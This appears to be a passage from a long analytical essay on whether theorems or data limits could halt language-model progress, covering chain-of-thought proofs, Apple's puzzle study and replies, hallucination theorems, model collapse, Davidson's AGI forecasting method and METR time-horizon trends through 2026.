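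Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the shuffling task. Without written steps, the networks' accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than guessing among five cups. With written steps, they did well. In a third version, the networks were trained on the intermediate orders as extra targets but could not write them down before answering, and this extra training did not make up for the missing steps. The proof also explains why Wei and colleagues had found that a row of dots was no substitute for written steps. Dots take up as many passes but don't record intermediate results.

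These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Developers made progress on that problem with reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. During training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the steps in successful attempts become more likely.

As with *Perceptrons*, the original theorem was correct about a restricted machine but did not cover a less restricted one. Nobody could train the less restricted machine in 1969, whereas people were already using its counterpart in 2022. The limit still applies when a model answers without writing out intermediate steps. Writing them out avoids the limit but takes time, because the model has to write them one after another, and adding processors does little to speed up a chain of a million steps.

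### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models also had a limit (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. The models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, swap two rows of checkers, restack blocks, and take pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent was there. A simulator checked every move.

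"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without reasoning first. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model failed completely. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near the point of collapse they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help.

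Some readers took this as evidence against the whole approach. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, points out that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and concludes that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". Its author admits that the argument is weaker because many people also fail with eight discs.

The study was seriously flawed because the Apple researchers counted the models' failures on river puzzles that have no solution. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. The puzzle cannot be solved with six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short to save space. When asked instead for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, several models nearly always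 wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues then restricted the river puzzle to fewer than six pairs, but stood by their main finding. The models had failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake usually came at around move 40, long before a model could run out of output space. They also objected that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so a model that can write one shows little about its reasoning.

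Later tests supported each side on one point. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight discs. But it reliably solved river-crossing puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hardest solvable cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few sequences of moves that work. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and never ran out, so lack of space was not the main problem there either.

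A sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that a model cannot reason. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, it solves the puzzle 73 per cent of the time with five discs (31 moves), 8 per cent with eight discs, and 0.003 per cent with ten (1,023 moves). Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, steady error rate can cause a steep fall. But a steady error rate can't be the full explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with ten.

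If the problem is mainly an accumulation of small errors, correcting them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with over a million moves into single moves. For each move, they asked a model repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes, k, ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

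(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of a mistake on each move is about one in 100 million, so the chance of any mistake in a million moves is about 1 per cent. The researchers also threw out badly formatted answers, which tended to contain other errors. Their system completed the puzzle without a mistake using relatively small, non-reasoning models. As in quantum computing, components that fail rarely enough can form a system that hardly ever fails. But the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step, which is much harder to do for a task like running a company.

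By 2026 newer models did better without this kind of help. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of them and Gemini 3 Pro over 70 per cent. Performance still fell sharply, most of all between the third and fourth levels, and nearly all the models failed at Sudoku. Utsho and colleagues take the sudden falls as a sign of "brittle" rules of thumb, though the formula they give for accumulating errors also predicts a sudden fall. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at stacking blocks, even when the puzzle is disguised.

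Developers have since released stronger models than any of these. In ordinary use, a model can also write and run a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, so it doesn't have to get every move right itself.

### Must language models make things up?

Language models sometimes make false statements fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Several theorists have tried to prove that this is unavoidable. It matters whether they show that a model will make some errors or that its errors cannot be rare.

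Ziwei Xu and colleagues gave a proof of the first kind in 2024, using a diagonal argument like Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose we number all the models anyone could build, and the questions too. We define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong.

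These "right answers" are constructed only to contradict the models. A model could also get one question wrong and still correctly answer every question anyone asks it. Karpowicz (2025), surveying this work in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, cites a 2025 result by Suzuki and colleagues that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. This is compatible with the result from Xu's group, who asked whether a model ever errs, not how often.

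In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a calibrated language model must hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. In a calibrated model, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements to which the model gives a 70 per cent probability are true.

Valiant's urn helps explain why. If 200 of the first 1,000 marbles are of types drawn only once, the next marble has about a 20 per cent chance of being a new type. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts are missing from it. The theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, so a model cannot work out the missing ones. A calibrated model still gives the missing facts about the right total probability, but it has to spread this over many possible dates, nearly all of them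 wrong.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended earlier work by comparing how models generate statements with how well they can classify them. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used to classify them as valid or invalid. If the training data are too sparse or complex for it to do this well, it will also make errors when it generates text.

The proof about birthdays doesn't apply to a model that looks a birthday up or answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think models guess partly because of how people test them. Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.4 points on average. Some tests now penalise mistakes. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual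 knowledge, GPT-5.5 had the highest share of right answers in 2026, at 57 per cent, but came third on the score that penalises confident errors.

Karpowicz's own theorem concerns a trade-off within the model. Suppose a user asks how negotiations between two countries ended, but the model has learned only that they were discussing trade. It can invent an agreement, refuse to answer, or report only that the countries discussed trade, which disappoints the user. Karpowicz treats the parts of a network as bidders competing to influence the answer. When they compete over information they all hold, no method of combining them can meet four desirable conditions at once: the parts report their information truthfully, the answer is no more confident than that information supports, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best available.

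The surplus confidence arises only when the parts disagree. Suppose one part gives the next word a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and the word does come next. The usual penalty for a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The two penalties are therefore 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20. Averaging the two forecasts first gives a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69, so the combined forecast scores better than its parts do on average.

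Karpowicz cautions that the theorem holds only under its stated conditions and depends on how one measures each part's contribution. It doesn't show that the answer is false, since an overconfident model can still be right. A developer who wants a truthful medical assistant can accept less satisfying answers.

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes a broader limit, that no AI system can combine a wide range of tasks with certainty about its answers. Floridi defines certainty as 1 minus the chance of error on the worst possible input, so a system that answered a billion questions correctly but always failed on one other would have a certainty of 0. A proof of the conjecture would not show that errors have to be common.

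Hallucination rates vary widely with the kind of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They hallucinated 2.8 and 3.7 per cent of the time on questions that a careful reader could answer from the text provided, and extended reasoning reduced these rates to 1.1 and 1.7 per cent. The rates were about 20 per cent on questions about what would happen next, and extended reasoning raised them to 24.0 and 25.2 per cent. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to invent plausible events. Developers can evidently make errors rare on some tasks, and no theorem shows that the higher rates cannot be reduced.

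### The supply of text

A shortage of training data could also limit language models, because people have written a finite amount of text. Developers began to need much more text after an experimental result in 2022.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's errors fall as it gets more weights, text and computation. By their formulas, a developer with 100 times more computation should make the model about 29 times larger but train it on only about 3.5 times more text. GPT-3, released that year, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

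In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported from over 400 training runs that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion as computation increases. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and outperformed it, although Gopher was four times larger and had trained on less than a quarter as much text. Hoffmann's group thought earlier researchers had underrated short training runs because they had judged them partly by results from the middle of longer runs, before the network had settled.

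Developers switched to training on far more text, which raised the question of when the text would run out. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens. If trends continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

Models can generate more training text, but using it seemed to lead to another barrier. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when each one trains on the output of the one before, an effect they called model collapse. In one experiment, the ninth model in the sequence continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Many people concluded that AI-written web pages would ruin future models.

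When language models learn only from the output of earlier models, rare words disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human writing, and a model that has learned this frequency writes 1,000 words. There is a 37 per cent chance that the word won't appear. If it doesn't, a new model that learns only from those 1,000 words will never use it, and neither will any later one. Each generation loses more rare words in this way.

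The argument assumes that generated text replaces the original. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens if developers keep the real data and add generated text to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data adds the same amount of error each time, so the tenth generation has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the second generation adds a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the original error. They found a similar difference when they trained language models.

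Keeping the real data prevents collapse when a model trains on its own output. Reasoning models can also improve through such training, because a program checks their answers and the training procedure can then favour the successful attempts. The checker provides information that the model did not have. Developers can create many problems with checkable answers in mathematics and programming, but this is harder for tasks like giving good advice, where no program can check the answer.

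The supply of human writing is still limited, and the period in which Villalobos and colleagues expected it to run out has begun. So far the shortage has changed what developers train on but has not stopped progress. Sevilla and colleagues had also expected that data would not prevent much larger training runs by 2030.

### Which limits still matter

Developers have responded to these limits in different ways:

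| Limit | What it depends on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer cannot do long sequential tasks in one pass | The model has to answer at once | Bypassed by written steps |
| Reasoning models collapse on long puzzles | Nothing catches small errors | Largely bypassed by programs, voting and stronger models |
| Every model gets some question wrong | One error counts as failure | Ignored |
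| Models hallucinate facts they saw once | The model has to answer from memory | Still binding unless it looks the fact up or admits ignorance |
| No answer meets all four of Karpowicz's conditions | Parts of the model compete over a fact | Ignored |
| Models collapse when they train on their own output | Generated text replaces real text | Bypassed by keeping real text and checking new text |
| Human writing will run out | Training needs ever more of it | Still binding, but other data can partly replace it |

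None of the proofs redirected the research. The two largest changes in how developers build language models, training on more text and having models write out their reasoning, came from experiments. Kaplan's formulas had looked like a well-measured law, and leading laboratories had planned expensive models around them, until Hoffmann's group repeated the measurements and got a different result. The theorems about written reasoning came after people had found that it worked. To stop the present approach, a theorem would have to cover models that write out their reasoning, use other programs and are allowed occasional mistakes.

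## The probability of an unforeseen barrier, 2021–2026

Forecasters can estimate the probability of something that has never happened from how long people have waited for it. Tom Davidson did this for AGI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on the risks of AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how much effort people were putting into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet, and he asked when that person should expect AGI. The same method can give a probability for a barrier, though the answer depends heavily on the forecaster's initial assumptions.

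### Years of effort as trials

Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or doesn't. He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. We add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials, then use the share of successes in the total as the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds.

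By 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, counting from 1956. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to that record. This makes one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80 per cent. The chance of AGI by 2036 was therefore about 20 per cent.

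Before any research has taken place, Laplace's rule is based only on the imaginary success and failure, so it gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. These figures are obviously too high, because hardly any ambitious project succeeds that quickly. The result also depends on the length of each trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success in the first decade is 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with one-month trials.

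Davidson replaced the 50 per cent with a lower first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort. If that probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. When N is large, each failure changes the estimate less. After 64 failures, Laplace's estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/66, but an estimate that started at 1/300 falls only to 1/364.

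### Choosing the first-trial probability

To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | About 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
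| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 25 per cent chance of success within a century. Davidson reached the 1/300 figure by listing 11 successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, and allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out. Davidson checked this figure against the technologies of 2020. If ten fields were each trying to transform the world, a high probability would predict several transformations every decade. The figure for conjectures came from AI Impacts data on how long mathematicians took to settle them, collected well before the AI proofs of 2026.

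Davidson thought all four arguments were fairly weak. He preferred values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, which gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. The chance rose to 8 per cent when he counted trials by the growth in research effort, and to 15 per cent when he counted them by the growth in computation. Research effort and computation were both growing fast, so each calendar year contained more trials. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

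### How optimism turns into pessimism

These calculations assume that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Davidson therefore gave an initial weight of 10 per cent to AGI being impossible in his central estimate, and 20 per cent in his most cautious one. He chose both figures by intuition.

Suppose we start with 20 per cent on "impossible" and then see 64 years without AGI. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures are certain. If it is possible and the first-trial probability is 1/100, the chance of 64 failures is 99/163, or about 61 per cent. The weight on "impossible" then rises to

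0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61) ≈ 0.29.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 failures is only 1/65, or about 1.5 per cent, and the weight rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.015) ≈ 0.94.

(Davidson once gave this figure as 92 per cent, but the formula gives 94.) The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 1 per cent under Laplace's rule, compared with 6 per cent under the lower first-trial probability.

The more optimistic assumption leads to the more pessimistic conclusion because it implied that early success was likely, and that success did not come. Someone who expects a bus every minute will decide after an hour that the route has closed, while someone who expects one every two hours will keep waiting. Davidson considered such large swings a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

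By design, the model does not account for how close researchers have come. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, extending the calculation to 70 years of failure, up to 2026, raises the weight on "impossible" from 29 to 30 per cent. Yet between 2021 and 2026, AI went from writing passable paragraphs to finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance. Nobody who knew about this progress would have become more doubtful that AGI is possible.

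Davidson also set aside theorems from computer science because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust for such evidence. His 10 to 20 per cent therefore doesn't reflect any of the proofs about learning or transformers. It is also not the probability of a halt, because a result could stop nearly all work on AI for thirty years, or rule out only neural networks, and still leave AGI possible.

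### The same calculation for a barrier

We can apply the formula to barriers by treating each year as a trial that may produce a halting result. This illustration is mine, not Davidson's. In the 14 years since the ImageNet competition of 2012, deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, has had no such result. After n years without one, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(N − 1 + n + m).

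| First-trial probability | Chance of a halting result in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 10/25 = 40% |
| 1/100 | 10/123 ≈ 8% |
| 1/1000 | 10/1023 ≈ 1% |

Every row uses the same evidence, so the results differ only because the first-trial probabilities differ. Fourteen years of evidence is too little to correct for a bad choice of that probability.

Starting the count in 1986, when backpropagation became widely known, lowers the estimate from 40 to 20 per cent under Laplace's rule, and from 8 to 7 per cent with a first-trial probability of 1/100. Future years may also contain more trials than past ones, because AI systems now prove theorems. If each of the next ten years brings as much theoretical work as four earlier ones, there will be 40 trials, and the 8 per cent estimate rises to 26.

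The best way to choose the first-trial probability would be to count how often similar programmes have halted. As an invented example, if 100 programmes had lasted 40 years each on average and unexpected results had halted five of them, there would have been five halts in 4,000 years of work, or about one in 800 a year. Nobody appears to have made a systematic count. In 2021 Davidson listed "How often do STEM fields achieve their central aims?" among the questions he wanted someone to research. A historian would have to list the programmes without knowing how they ended, for instance from old grant records, to avoid favouring the famous failures.

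### The trend in time horizons

Without such a count, forecasters can look for signs that AI progress is slowing. The measure they discuss most comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. To estimate this, METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

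The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 110 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Horizons have therefore been doubling faster.

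The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A bend in the trend could therefore come from the scale rather than a barrier.

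Growth towards a ceiling usually follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first. METR says such a curve fits the horizon poorly because there has been no sign of slowing, but the horizon could be approaching a ceiling without showing it yet. Suppose it starts at one hour and the ceiling is 1,000 hours. After five doubling periods, the horizon would be 31 hours, compared with 32 if there were no ceiling, a difference too small to measure. After ten periods, it would be 506 hours instead of 1,024, an obvious difference. At the present pace, the second five periods would take 18 months.

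The trend is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet reached a barrier on tasks of this kind, but it is little evidence about whether AI will reach one in a few years. It also does not help predict a proof that such a barrier exists. Hilbert, for example, believed in 1928 that his group needed only one more elementary theorem to succeed.

### Weaker results on judgement

METR's standard tasks have answers that a program can check, which makes them easier to train for. Models do worse when someone has to judge the quality of the work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

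Epoch AI found a similar weakness in research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Two newer models did better but already knew about the technique, so their results don't show whether AI is getting better at inventing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

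If a barrier is near, it may well be in ordinary research work. But a low score on research tasks could also mean that models started further behind and are still improving, so the change over time matters more than the level. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's trend. The estimated length of tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap is growing. Naam gives good reason to doubt that these time horizons measure ordinary research work. But OpenAI's internal horizon was still rising, though more slowly than the estimates.

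### Telling a barrier from a shortage

If progress slowed, a barrier would be only one possible explanation. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation has made the time horizon four times longer. If developers run short of money, chips or electricity, computation grows more slowly and so does the horizon, but each tenfold increase still quadruples it. At a barrier, the horizon stops growing even though developers keep adding computation. A test can also become too easy to measure further progress. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier tasks, and has since added longer ones.

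| Cause of the slowdown | Money and computation | Gain from a tenfold increase in computation | Where progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of money, chips or power | Growth slows first | Stays the same | On most tasks |
| Barrier | Can keep growing | Falls towards nothing | On the same kinds of task at every company |
| Test too easy | Can keep growing | Disappears on that test | On one test, but not on a harder one |

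These causes can overlap. Investors who saw a barrier in the results might withdraw their money, and outsiders would then see a shortage of funds. In the 1960s the Minos group at SRI ran out of money at about the time it failed to train a second layer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change in pace by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of a trend and checking which best predicted the later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, had improved at a steady rate. Two of the eight curves allowed for a change to a slower pace, but none levelled off, so the test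 could detect a slowdown but could not show whether there was a ceiling.

Data from Anthropic offer a rough test of whether computation is already the main constraint. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

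Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the supply of research labour had sped up but the supply of computation had not. He reasons that if experiments already needed more computation than the company had, the extra labour would have made little difference. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously thought. But he thinks a shortage of computation could still hold research back later, and that some new methods may work only in larger models than anyone can yet train.

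Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret that evidence. A plateau would probably appear first in private data of this kind.

### What forecasters expected

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging the method rather than the goal, and they answered before AI had proved any major conjecture.

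Forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to Cotra's original forecast, although METR had measured it on different tasks.

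*METR Time Horizons* predicted that in 2026 or 2027 growth in time horizons would slow from its rate of about tenfold a year. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computation they spent on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, and could not keep increasing it so fast once it took up a large share of their budgets. This would be a limit on resources, not a barrier. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. None of these forecasts gives a separate probability for an unforeseen theorem.
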